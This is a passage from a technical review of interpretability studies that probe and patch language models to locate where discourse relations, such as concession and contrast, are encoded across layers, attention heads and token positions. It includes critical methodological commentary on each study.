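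DAS works as a rough filter. The heads it selected were in the top 10% for all three versions of BART that Li and colleagues examined closely, but they were never the best. A high DAS shows only that attention is strong along the tree's links, which can also happen when the tree is wrong. The method failed badly with DialoGPT, a decoder-only model trained on conversations. The heads it chose scored 42.7 over all dialogues and 36.2 per dialogue, while the model's best head scored 56.2.

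The best attention head was in a deep layer, and it was the same head in all three versions of BART. The three versions share the same pretraining, so they count as little more than one observation. The head's depth agrees with Huber and Carenini's results on constituency trees but not on dependency trees, where they saw no clear preference for depth.

### Why the methods disagree about depth

For BERT, part of the conflict with the pairwise probes comes from pooling. Koto and colleagues got a steep relation curve using the [CLS] vector, while Zhu and colleagues got a nearly flat one using all the tokens.

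The tasks also require different information. A pairwise probe predicts the relation between two particular spans, while the document probe predicts only totals. Counting "but" and "however" may be enough to estimate how many contrasts a review contains, and the lower layers preserve those words well. This could also help explain why GPT-2's lower layers did best for Zhu and colleagues, as it could for GPT-2's layer-1 peak on the PDTB.

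Trees built from attention require no relation labels. Replacing "because" with "so" would reverse cause and effect and should change a relation probe's prediction, but the tree could stay the same. The tree-building algorithm also always treats strong attention as closeness, while a probe can learn any pattern that predicts the label. A layer could encode a relation clearly in its hidden states even if none of its attention heads produced a good tree. *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (2025) trains classifiers on the attention scores of larger models instead of using this fixed rule.

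An attention head is also a much smaller unit than a layer. When Li and colleagues averaged all 16 heads in each layer and used 50 labelled dialogues to choose the best layer, the fine-tuned BART scored 56.4, below both the simple rule and the 59.3 of its best single head. Xiao and colleagues found a similar gap in a six-layer summarization model, whose best head got 34.5% of dependencies right on GUM, compared with 19.5% for an average over the heads of a layer. When they retrained the model from different random starting weights, one head again stood out, often in the second layer but not always in the same position. The depth of the best head may therefore be partly due to chance in training, and it is weak evidence of which layer's combined output makes discourse relations easiest to decode.

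## Probes of large decoder-only models

A classifier trained on attention weights can go beyond the fixed rule of the tree-building methods if different relations have different attention patterns. *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, by Florian Eichin, Yang Janet Liu, Barbara Plank and Michael Hedderich, tests this on 23 decoder-only models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. In the one model they examined layer by layer, accuracy levels off between a quarter and two fifths of the way up, while BERT's best layers for relations are about two thirds of the way up.

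### Three numbers per attention head

The texts come from DISRPT, a benchmark that puts discourse datasets into a common format. The 2023 edition has 26 datasets in 13 languages, with 224,281 relations, more than half of them in English. The datasets follow four frameworks: RST, the PDTB scheme, discourse dependencies, and Segmented Discourse Representation Theory, which represents a text as a graph. Each framework has its own labels, so Eichin and colleagues mapped all the labels to a shared set of 17. Concession and contrast, for example, both become "adversative".

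The model processes up to 4,000 tokens of a document at once. For two spans $S_1$ and $S_2$, with $S_1$ first, the probe receives three numbers from head $h$ in layer $l$:

$$C^{(l,h)} = \max_{i \in S_2,\; j \in S_1} a_{ij}^{(l,h)}, \qquad D_m^{(l,h)} = \max_{i,j \in S_m} a_{ij}^{(l,h)} \quad (m = 1, 2)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. $C$ is the largest weight from the second span to the first, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the largest weights within each span. Suppose that in one head the weight from "because" to "flooded" is 0.4, and no other weight from the second clause to the first is larger. Then $C$ is 0.4 for that head.

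A model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer yields a vector $z$ of $3LH$ numbers, which goes to a two-layer classifier:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns each output into a number between 0 and 1, and the hidden layer has 512 units. For the layer curves, Eichin and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the $3H$ numbers from each layer.

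This probe takes attention weights as input, not hidden states. Eichin and colleagues chose them because information moves between tokens only through attention, so a prediction that depends on a discourse relation has to use it. But the weights show only where a head draws information from, not what that information is. Layer depths are also shifted slightly relative to hidden-state probes, because a layer computes its attention weights from the previous layer's output.

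Taking the maximum may also introduce a shortcut. A span of five tokens has 15 weights, while a span of 50 has 1,275, so longer spans will tend to have a higher maximum. The maximum could therefore give the probe partial information about span length, which is likely to vary with the dataset and the relation.

One of their checks suggests that cues of this kind matter. For Phi-4, a mostly English model, accuracy was 51.9% with all three numbers per head, 46.9% with only the attention between the spans, and 41.3% with only the attention within them. The within-span weights don't link the spans, yet they account for a large part of the score. The test isn't clean, though, because the model has already processed the first span when it computes the weights in the second.

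### Model size and languages

The table gives the average accuracy over the 26 datasets for nine of the models.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Benchmark languages officially supported | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-35B | 35 | 11 of 13 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73 | 10 of 13 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71 | 7 of 13 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15 | 10 of 13 | 54.5 |
| Phi-4 | 15 | 1 of 13 | 51.6 |
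| Emma-500 | 7 | 13 of 13 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 7 of 13 | 50.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 7 of 13 | 49.1 |
| BLOOM-7B | 7 | 7 of 13 | 43.8 |

For comparison, Eichin and colleagues fine-tuned DisCoDisCo, which won the 2021 DISRPT competition, on all the datasets together. It reached 47.9%, slightly below even the probe of the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 10.3 points below the probe of Aya-23-35B.

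This result is less impressive than it sounds, because separate DisCoDisCo models for each dataset averaged 65.7%, well above every probe. The combined version evidently performed worse because it had to handle 26 datasets at once, and it used a fairly small model, the base version of XLM-RoBERTa. In *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) show that a single model can do much better. They fine-tuned all the weights of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and reached 71.28%, though they used the larger 2025 benchmark, with a different set of 17 labels, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. To stay within the competition's size limit, they removed the layer whose output was most similar to its input. After fine-tuning, the shortened model did about as well as the full one.

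Within the Llama and Qwen families, accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of model size. Part of this rise may come from the probe, which gets more inputs from larger models because they have more attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads and supplies 3,072 numbers, while Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads and supplies 15,360. The number of inputs can't fully explain accuracy, since Aya-23-35B scores highest with half as many as the 70B Llama. Eichin and colleagues credit multilingual training, which seems plausible given the gap between Phi-4 and the equally large Qwen2.5-14B, although BLOOM's training was also multilingual and its probes were among the worst.

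### The layer curves of Aya-23-35B

Eichin and colleagues examined only their best model, Aya-23-35B, layer by layer. It has 40 layers, so layer 10 is a quarter of the way up.

| Result | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stops rising quickly and levels off | about 10–15 | 25–38% |
| Structuring and topic-management relations peak | about 5–15 | 13–38% |
| Adversative and enablement relations peak | about 10–20 | 25–50% |
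| Accuracy rises again for Chinese, Turkish and Thai | last layer | 100% |

After the plateau, accuracy falls by about 5–10% for the Romance, Germanic and Indo-European groups, by almost 50% for Turkish and Thai, and by less than that for Chinese. Eichin and colleagues don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative declines, but the difference between the groups is large either way.

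The plateau starts earlier than the peaks in smaller models. GPT-2's relation score peaked at layer 7 of 12, or 58% of the way up, in Koto and colleagues' probes. Those probes read hidden states, not attention, so the comparison doesn't establish that larger models work out discourse relations at a lower relative depth. Attention probes could well peak earlier even in the same model, because a model may need to link two clauses through attention before its hidden states can encode the relation between them.

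A single probe given all the layers put considerable weight on the early ones and on layers 30 to 38, which are 75–95% of the way up. Eichin and colleagues suggest that the model progressively refines its discourse representations in these later layers. Those layers may add something that the lower ones lack, but a probe also needs larger weights when its inputs are small, so the weights alone don't show how informative a layer is.

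The differences between relations are hard to interpret. Structuring covers lists and alternatives. Topic management includes more than large-scale organization, because the unified scheme also puts the PDTB's conjunction relations, typically signalled by "and", under topic change. The early peak may therefore reflect a common connective more than any tracking of topics. Adversative relations and enablement, which covers goals and purposes, also have fairly distinctive markers, such as "but" and "in order to".

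The probe classified explanation and evaluation poorly at every layer. The poor results for explanation may be due as much to the labels as to the model. The scheme has separate labels for "causal" and "explanation", but the burst pipe in the library passage both causes and explains the flood. The probe also often confused elaboration with explanation and with framing, which provides background. It labelled most comparisons as adversative, which Eichin and colleagues traced to datasets that don't distinguish similarities from differences.

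### Shared representations in the middle layers

Eichin and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent discourse relations similarly across languages, while language-specific features return near the output. This would explain the late drop in Turkish and Thai and the rise at the last layer.

There is good evidence that some information about discourse relations carries over between languages. A probe of Aya-23-35B trained only on English correctly classified 49% of Spanish relations, 48.2% of Portuguese and 45.3% of French. Training on all the languages instead of only Turkish raised the Turkish score by 6.9 points. But these probes received all the layers at once, so their results can't show at which depth the languages are most alike.

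The layer curves don't show this either. Each curve seems to come from a probe trained and tested on the same language or group of languages, so a Turkish probe could do well at layer 35 even if the model represented Turkish and English completely differently there. The Turkish probe's drop would mean only that Turkish relations had become harder to decode from attention, whether or not they still resembled English ones. The right test would be to train a probe on English at each layer and test it on Turkish at the same layer.

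Too little training could also explain some of the drop. Turkish has only 3,762 relations in total, and Eichin and colleagues trained the layer probes for 20 passes over the data in batches of 64. That makes fewer than 1,200 updates, unless they kept the 10,000-update minimum they had set for the full probes. Thai has more data, but all its relations are explicit, so its curve may mostly show where the heads respond to connectives.

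A study of the smaller Aya-23-8B gives the shared-representation idea partial support. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) applied the model's final output step to its intermediate hidden states to see which words each layer would predict. When the model translated from English to Chinese, several languages, including Japanese, were active in layers 20 to 27 of 32, though English was the strongest. The same relative depth in Aya-23-35B is about layers 25 to 34, long after the discourse plateau begins. But the method only detects information in a form close to output words, so it could easily miss shared representations in earlier layers.

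Trinley and colleagues also looked for neurons that respond to particular mixtures of languages. They found them mainly in the last five layers, with a spike in the last one. This fits the idea that language-specific features return near the output, but the spike can't explain why the discourse score rises in the last layer. The neurons are in the feed-forward network, and each layer computes its attention weights without using its own feed-forward output, so only neurons in earlier layers could have affected the discourse probe's input.

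Middle layers also do well when only one language is involved. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested hidden states from every layer on 32 English tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions and grouping forum posts by topic. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the average improvement ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model. The best layer was often near the middle. The comparison is bound to favour intermediate layers because it picks the best of many, but that alone is unlikely to produce a 16% improvement. None of the tasks involved discourse relations.

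To explain the pattern, Skean and colleagues measured how varied the token vectors of a text are at each layer. If $Z$ is the matrix of token vectors and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, their measure is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

This measure is 0 if all the token vectors point in the same direction, and $\log n$ if there are $n$ vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. It dips sharply in the middle layers of Pythia, a decoder-only model, but stays high throughout BERT. Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to next-word prediction, which they think leads the middle layers to discard details and keep what is more generally useful.

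Their best evidence for this comes from image models. A model that predicts the next patch of an image had a similar dip and did best at its middle layers, while four image models with other training objectives kept improving up to the last layer. But BERT's middle layers also outperformed its last one, although it has no comparable dip, so compression can't be the only reason that middle layers do well.

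Given the English results, a shared multilingual space is not needed to explain the curve's basic shape, an early rise and a late decline. It might still explain why the decline is so much steeper in some languages than in others. "Middle" is also a rather loose description of where relations are found. The discourse plateau in Aya-23-35B begins at 25–38% of the depth, while Odonnat and colleagues recommended 60% for text classification.

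### Incoherent stories

A text can also be incoherent, as when Mary, a vegetarian, orders a cheeseburger. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 pairs of short stories, 18 of them from a psychological study of reading. The two versions of each story differ only in a passage in the middle. In one pair, Tim puts on old faded jeans, which conflicts with his plans only in the version where he is going to a formal restaurant. The target sentence about the jeans is the same in both versions, so a probe at its last token has to rely on information from earlier in the story to tell them apart.

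A linear probe was trained on each layer of six models to tell the coherent version of a story from the incoherent one. Both versions of each story were kept in the same data split, so the probe was never trained on one and tested on the other. Chance accuracy was 50%.

| Model | Probe at end of target sentence (%) | Probe at end of story (%) | Perplexity of target sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
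| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0 | 66.7 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2 | 81.7 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85.0 | 60.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.2 | 62.5 | 77.2 |

Accuracy at the target sentence was at least 80% in every model and usually highest in the middle to upper layers. With only 50 stories, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about five points, so the data can't show more exactly where accuracy peaks. If the table reports each model's best layer, as seems likely, that selection also makes the scores a little too high.

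The last column gives a useful baseline, perplexity, which measures how improbable the target sentence is according to the model's own next-word predictions. Perplexity separated the two versions nearly as well as the probe did in some models, and slightly better in the smaller Llama. The probe may therefore detect only that a sentence is unexpected, and good stories also contain many unexpected events. de Langis and colleagues acknowledge this problem but can't resolve it with their stories. A probe placed just before the target sentence would have been another helpful control. Nothing has gone wrong in the story at that point, so any accuracy above 50% would have to come from differences in how the middle passages were written.

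By the end of the story, accuracy had dropped by 12 to 25 points. This is weak evidence that the models had lost the information about the contradiction, because it may have stayed at the target sentence. Later tokens can still attend to that sentence, so the models don't have to encode the contradiction in every one of them.

### Why token position matters as much as depth

The causal mask in a decoder-only model limits each token's representation to the text up to that token, so a probe at a later token has access to more of the text. A probe at a higher layer has access to the result of more processing. If a relation first becomes decodable at token $i$ in the output of layer $l$, attention can't carry it to a later token before layer $l+1$. The best layer for probing a later token may therefore be higher, even though the model computed the relation much earlier.

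In the second sentence of the library passage, the hidden state at "Although" can encode that a concession is coming, but not what is being conceded. At "shelves", it can encode the flood water but not the maps. It can encode why the outcome is surprising only at "survived", when the model has processed both clauses. A probe for "concession" could do well at all three tokens, but at the first it would be detecting little more than the connective.

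Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, probed an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with 32 layers at two positions, the connective ("so" or "yet") and the last token of the prompt. In one example, John studied hard, and the model had to choose whether he was "able" or "unable" to pass the exam. The right answer was "able" after "so" and "unable" after "yet". Bhattacharyya and Wein trained a probe on each attention head to predict the answer. At the connective, the probes on two heads in layer 3 were already almost perfect, though the highest scores were mostly in layers 8 to 16. At the last token, the probes on most heads did well only after layer 11, and several came close to perfect in layers 13 and 14.

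The earliest near-perfect heads are about 10% of the way up the model at one token and 40% at the other. The heads in layer 3 may only be recognizing the connective. With a positive verb such as "studied", "so" always goes with "able" and "yet" with "unable", and a probe that recognized the connective would be right every time. With a negative verb the pattern reverses, as in "She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team." Bhattacharyya and Wein don't make clear how much the probes' examples mixed the two kinds of verb. The test set had only 30 samples.

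Position can make a large difference at a fixed depth too. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied coherence illusions, in which an incoherent text seems coherent because a misleading word matches what comes next. In one of the Dutch stories, Megan eats a yellow pear but not a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The earlier mention of an apple makes the mistake easy to miss. Each story has four versions, depending on whether the fruit she ate and the fruit she didn't eat match the final one.

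The study probed only the last layer of a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2, so it can't show which layer is best. The vectors for the four versions of the story were nearly the same at "again" but had clearly separated at "apple", two words later in the Dutch text. This makes sense, because the story could still turn out to be coherent until the fruit appears.

A linear probe identified the version with 71.88% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. This is less impressive than it seems, because a probe could reach 75% just by counting earlier mentions of the final fruit. The fruit has already appeared twice in one version, once in two versions and never in the fourth, so this probe would identify the first and last correctly and guess between the other two. Those two matter most, because they contain the same words but only one is coherent. Takmaz and colleagues also chose the best stage of training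 by its score on the test set, which can inflate the accuracy.

Attention roughly indicates which layers are involved in the same model. When a misleading fruit was present, some heads spread their attention differently at "again", and most of these heads were in the upper half of the layers. In EuroLLM, a larger multilingual model, the strongest differences were in the middle layers.

Many probes combine tokens, which hides the effect of position. Eichin and colleagues use maxima that can come from any pair of tokens in the two spans, so a peak at layer 10 might reflect the connective at the start of the second clause or the verb at its end. Researchers could separate the effects of position and depth by training a probe at every layer for each of several fixed positions, such as the connective, the end of the second span and the end of the text.

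## Interventions on layers and connections: which ones the model uses

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe can decode by changing an internal value and measuring the effect on the output. Two studies have done this for discourse relations, both using short texts with a connective. They suggest that a connective takes effect in the lower and middle layers, though probes can still decode relations from much higher layers.

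### Copying a value from one run into another

Activation patching needs two texts that differ in one respect, such as the connective. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. For a text such as "John studied hard, so he was", which continues with "able" or "unable", they could be:

1. Run the model on the source text, with "so", and save its internal values.
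2. Run it on the base text, with "yet", and record its output.
3. Run it on the base text again, but replace one internal value with the saved one, and record the output.

The value can be a token's hidden state at one layer, the output of an attention head, or something smaller. The usual measure of the output is a difference in logits, the model's raw scores for each word before it turns them into probabilities. If $D$ is the logit of "able" minus the logit of "unable", the normalised effect is

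$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{base}}}{D_{\text{source}} - D_{\text{base}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the copied value left $D$ unchanged, and 1 means it fully restored $D$ to its value in the source run. Suppose $D$ is 3 in the source run, with "so", and −2 in the run with "yet". If copying a value from layer 10 raises $D$ from −2 to 2, the effect is 4/5, or 0.8. If copying one from layer 25 raises it only to −1.5, the effect is 0.1. The model's answer flips when $D$ crosses zero, which happens here at an effect of 0.4.

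The direction of copying affects what a patching experiment shows. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that restoring an answer shows that a value is sufficient, while breaking an answer shows that it is necessary. If two attention heads carry the same information, either one may be enough to restore the answer, but removing only one may have no effect.

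A large model has too many connections to patch one by one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each value by the gradient of the output, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found that these estimates correlated only weakly with the exact effects on a programming task ($R^2 = 0.27$), but were still good at finding the connections that earlier studies had identified as important.

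### Two endings for a hungry Bob

Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, applied this to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. Their prompt lists two endings, "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed", and then gives the opening "Bob is hungry" followed by either "so" or "but". The first ending is correct with "so" and the second with "but". A model that always preferred the same ending would therefore be right half the time.

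The dataset contains 27,754 items of this kind from four sources: 11,843 from the PDTB, 5,253 from a newer corpus with PDTB-style labels, 6,805 from an RST corpus, and 3,853 from chats between players of a board game. Each item's opening and original ending came from the corpora, and GPT-4o-mini wrote an alternative ending for each of five other connectives.

For each of 13 PDTB relations, Miao and Kan used attribution patching on 32 items to rank the model's connections. Each connection carries the output of one attention head or feed-forward network into a later one. They then copied the values on the top-ranked connections from the original run into the run with the other connective. They repeated this five times with different items.

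About 200 connections, or 0.2% of the total, recovered roughly 90% of the model's preference for the original ending. Randomly chosen connections recovered almost nothing until there were more than 1,000 of them. The ranking evidently found connections that matter for this task.

The 90% is on a different scale from the normalised effect. Miao and Kan divide the patched logit difference by the full model's difference on the original text, so 0% means that the model has no preference between the endings. Before any patching, the score is strongly negative because the model prefers the other ending. On average, the model prefers the right ending by 7.07 in the original version and by 6.59 in the other. With these averages, 90% on their scale corresponds to a normalised effect of about

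$$\frac{0.9 \times 7.07 + 6.59}{7.07 + 6.59} \approx 0.95$$

This conversion makes one of Miao and Kan's baselines look much stronger. The baseline is a known circuit (a set of connections that matter for one task) for picking the right name in sentences such as "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to", where the next word should be "John". When they patched this circuit, the result levelled off at about 50%, which they took as a sign that it lacks discourse skills. But 50% is a normalised effect of about 0.74, so patching the circuit moved the model nearly three quarters of the way from one ending to the other, although the circuit shares only about 20 connections with the discourse circuits. For conjunction ("and") and equivalence ("in other words"), it did as well as the discourse circuits or better.

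The result also doesn't show that 200 connections can do the task alone. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that when researchers copy values into a run on the altered text, the restored signal can also spread through connections outside the circuit. A stricter test would run the original text and replace the values on every connection except the chosen 200.

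### Fine-tuning and machine-written endings

GPT-2 medium could not do the task before fine-tuning. After training on the format alone, it was right 46% of the time on original items and 58% on altered ones, which is close to guessing. Miao and Kan then fine-tuned it on a separate half of the PDTB items, which raised both figures to 80%. This fine-tuning could have created or strengthened some of the important connections, so the circuits aren't direct evidence about the pretrained model. GPT-2 large gave similar results with fewer connections, but it was fine-tuned in a similar way.

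The machine-written endings may contain shortcuts. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to make the relation as obvious as possible, and to use negation or a signal of contrast where the new connective required a comparison. The model being studied could then learn to match "but" with negative wording without working out how hunger relates to a closed canteen. One author checked 40 items and judged them all valid. The first author also wrote 65 endings by hand, which gave a similar curve. The result is therefore less likely to depend on GPT-4o-mini's style, but hand-written endings can contain negative wording too.

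### Connections between layers 8 and 20

Miao and Kan also looked for circuits for five linguistic features: antonymy, synonymy, negation, modality (words such as "could" and "should") and coreference. Among the top 200 connections, those in the lower layers overlapped with the feature circuits. The connections specific to discourse ran from layers 8–16 to layers 10–20. Miao and Kan concluded that the lower layers process features used in discourse relations, while higher layers do more abstract discourse processing.

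The division between lower and higher layers may be real, but the prompts differed in more than discourse. To find the synonymy circuit, for example, Miao and Kan used prompts like "The road was narrow, and the alley even", with "slim" as the expected next word. Unlike the discourse prompt, this one doesn't offer two options. The connections that seem specific to discourse could therefore help the model compare the options and start writing the chosen one. Any two of the 13 relation circuits also shared between 80 and 120 of their top 200 connections, as one might expect if many of these connections served the task format. A two-option task with no discourse relation would be a good control.

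The overlap in the lower layers has similar problems. One of the negation prompts is "He expected an easy task, but it was", where the model should continue with "not". This prompt contains the discourse connective "but", so an overlap with the discourse circuits could come from that word instead of negation. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini may also have increased the overlap by adding negation to the discourse items.

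It is also unclear how the patching worked for these features. According to Miao and Kan, the two inputs had the same context and differed only in the target word. In GPT-2, identical contexts produce identical hidden states, so patching would change nothing at the point of prediction. The target word must have been part of the input in a way they don't explain.

### "Able" or "unable"

Bhattacharyya and Wein used larger models, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, without further fine-tuning. Both models have 32 layers. On the able/unable task, with no examples in the prompt, Llama reached an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral reached 0.80. Bhattacharyya and Wein patched only items that the model had answered correctly, and the layer numbers they discuss are for Llama.

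They also estimated how much each word in the prompt contributed to the answer. "So" pushed Llama towards "able" after positive verbs, and "yet" did the same after negative verbs, so Llama must combine the connective with information about the first clause.

Patching the attention output at "so" or "yet" changed the answer when the patch was applied in the early to middle layers. At the last token of the prompt, the same patch worked in somewhat later middle layers. Patching the output of the whole layer at the last token had little effect in lower layers and flipped the answer at around layer 15. Patching the feed-forward networks had very little effect at either position, though this doesn't rule out a joint contribution from several of them.

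Part of this pattern follows from the way the experiment works. If the two texts differ only in the connective, copying its starting vector is the same as replacing "yet" with "so". As expected, then, patching works in the lower layers. The layer where the effect disappears is more informative, because by then the later tokens must have received the information they use from the connective. The model computes the next word from the last token's final hidden state, so copying this state at layer 32 has to produce the source run's answer. For the last token, the useful finding is therefore the layer where the effect first appears.

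Read this way, the two curves are consistent. Information about the relation leaves the connective in the lower half of the model, and by about layer 15 the last token's hidden state contains enough of it to decide the answer. Bhattacharyya and Wein describe the upper layers as passive and write that swapping activations there can't reverse the output. That is plausible for a single layer's attention output, but it can't be true of the last token's whole hidden state, if that is what they mean by the output of a block.

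The exact layer is also uncertain. Bhattacharyya and Wein plotted changes in probability, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that probabilities can make a gradual change in the logits look sudden. The switch may therefore be spread over several layers around layer 15.

Patching the connective and the last token in separate runs also doesn't test the path from "so" to the answer. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one place at a time generally can't reveal whether a patch's effect would stay the same if another component changed. To test the path, researchers would have to change the connective's state and control the last token's state in the same run.

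### Where probes and patching agree

Bhattacharyya and Wein's probes used the same model and task, which makes this the most direct comparison available for discourse:

| Position in the prompt | Probes on attention heads | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| "So" or "yet" | Two heads in layer 3 nearly perfect, but most of the best heads in layers 8–16 | Changes the answer in early to middle layers |
| Last token | Most heads accurate after layer 11, several nearly perfect in layers 13 and 14 | Whole-layer output flips the answer at around layer 15 |

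Probing and patching agree closely at the last token, where the answer becomes easy to decode just before the hidden state can determine the output. They agree less closely at the connective, where patching already works in layers where most heads' probes do poorly. This is understandable because the probes had to predict "able" or "unable", while a patch only has to pass on the difference between "so" and "yet", which later layers can combine with the verb.

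With only 30 test items, "nearly perfect" is imprecise. A probe with a true accuracy of 85% would get at least 29 of 30 right about one time in 20, and there were 1,024 heads to try. The general rise around the middle layers is more reliable than the position of any particular head.

Bhattacharyya and Wein also trained probes to predict whether the verb, or the whole first clause, was positive or negative. The probes did well from about layer 5 to layer 15. Choosing the right word requires this information, and the probes can decode it before the answer flips at the last token. But Bhattacharyya and Wein didn't patch it separately, so the timing only suggests that Llama uses what the probes decode.

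The intervention results are also compatible with some of the other probe curves. In Koto and colleagues' probes, GPT-2's relation score peaked at layer 7 of 12, which corresponds to layer 14 of GPT-2 medium and falls within the range of discourse-specific connections. But that range covers about half the model, so many other peaks would have fitted too. The layer-1 peak that Huang and colleagues found on the PDTB fits the patching results at "so" and "yet", where the connective itself matters from the lower layers, despite seeming to contradict the other intervention results. The plateau in Aya-23-35B, at 25–38% of the depth, comes somewhat before the switch at the last token in Llama, at about 47%. This may only be because the Aya probes used attention weights instead of hidden states.

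### A decodable answer that was settled earlier

Probing and patching results differ most in the upper layers. In most models, relation scores fall only slightly after their peak, while patching the connective stops working long before the last layer. Layers add to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so once the last token's hidden state encodes "able", later layers can pass it on. A probe can then decode it from each later layer even if none of those layers helped compute it.

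A late patch can mislead in the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a value copied from a late layer already reflects everything the earlier layers did in the source run. If patching layer 25 restores the answer, the answer is present there, but the model may have computed it at layer 12.

Multiple-choice questions show a similar delay. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) probed Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B on questions with four lettered options. The position of the winning option was decodable in the middle layers right after the last option, but its letter became decodable only near the point where the model had to answer. Whether an option was correct also remained decodable into the final layers. A late peak for an output word may therefore reflect the model translating an earlier choice into the required form.

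Information can even be easy to decode from a place where it no longer affects the output. In the clearest example, from *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count objects, then probed and patched every layer. In the final layers, probes could predict the count from the tokens at the objects' positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect. In the middle layers, patching them changed the answer even though probes did poorly. Choosing the layer with the highest probe accuracy would therefore have missed the layers where these tokens affect the answer.

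The image model makes its prediction from the [CLS] token alone, so at its last layer no other token can affect the result. Similarly, at GPT-2's last layer, only the final token's hidden state can affect the next word after the text. Koto and colleagues averaged all the tokens in each span, so at layer 12 nearly all the vectors they averaged could no longer influence what GPT-2 would write next, though these vectors could still contain plenty of information about the relation.

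The mismatch extends beyond images to text. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found only about 12% overlap in Gemma 2 9B between the features most aligned with a truth probe and those to which the model's true/false answer was most sensitive.

### From two clauses to a whole document

In both discourse studies, the model chose between two answers after an explicit connective, without seeing the rest of the document. Miao and Kan also tested RST data, and about 200 connections from their PDTB circuits worked nearly as well on it as circuits found using the RST data. But they had mapped the RST relations to PDTB relations and turned each example into the same completion task, so the model never had to work out the tree, find the nucleus of a long span or relate one paragraph to another. The transfer shows that the model uses similar connections for relations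 from different corpora once they have the same form.

Patching also detects only components that respond to the difference between the two texts. A head that tracks the topic of a whole article could be essential for understanding it, yet have a patching effect of zero because its output is the same after "so" and "but". Heimersheim and Nanda warn more generally that patching results apply only to the kind of prompts the researchers used.

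Even a small change to the prompt can change which connections matter. When Bhattacharyya and Wein compared prompts with and without worked examples, only 51% of the 1,000 most important connections were the same, and for negative verbs only 33.9%. Within the same prompt format, positive and negative verbs shared 60.8% without examples and 79.4% with them. The prompt format therefore changed the circuit more than the type of verb did, so it is risky to assume the same connections would matter in an ordinary article.

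In one experiment, Miao and Kan went beyond explicit connectives. They took 100 pairs of statements such as "Girls like math" and "Boys like sports", where the relation could be contrast or similarity, and disrupted different discourse circuits by copying in values from an unrelated sentence. Disrupting the comparison circuits affected the prediction most, which they took as evidence that the model leans towards contrast. But these circuits might equally contain more connections that matter for any prediction. The pairs have no agreed relation to check the result against.

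Document structure would be harder to patch than a connective. In the library passage, "so" can replace "because" without changing any other words. The elaboration between the two sentences has no connective to replace, so changing it means rewriting a sentence. That changes the content as well as the relation, and the tokens of the two versions may no longer line up for copying. As a compromise, researchers could put "for example" or "however" between two long paragraphs and measure how the probabilities the model assigns to possible next sentences change. They could then vary the length of the paragraphs and see whether different layers become important.
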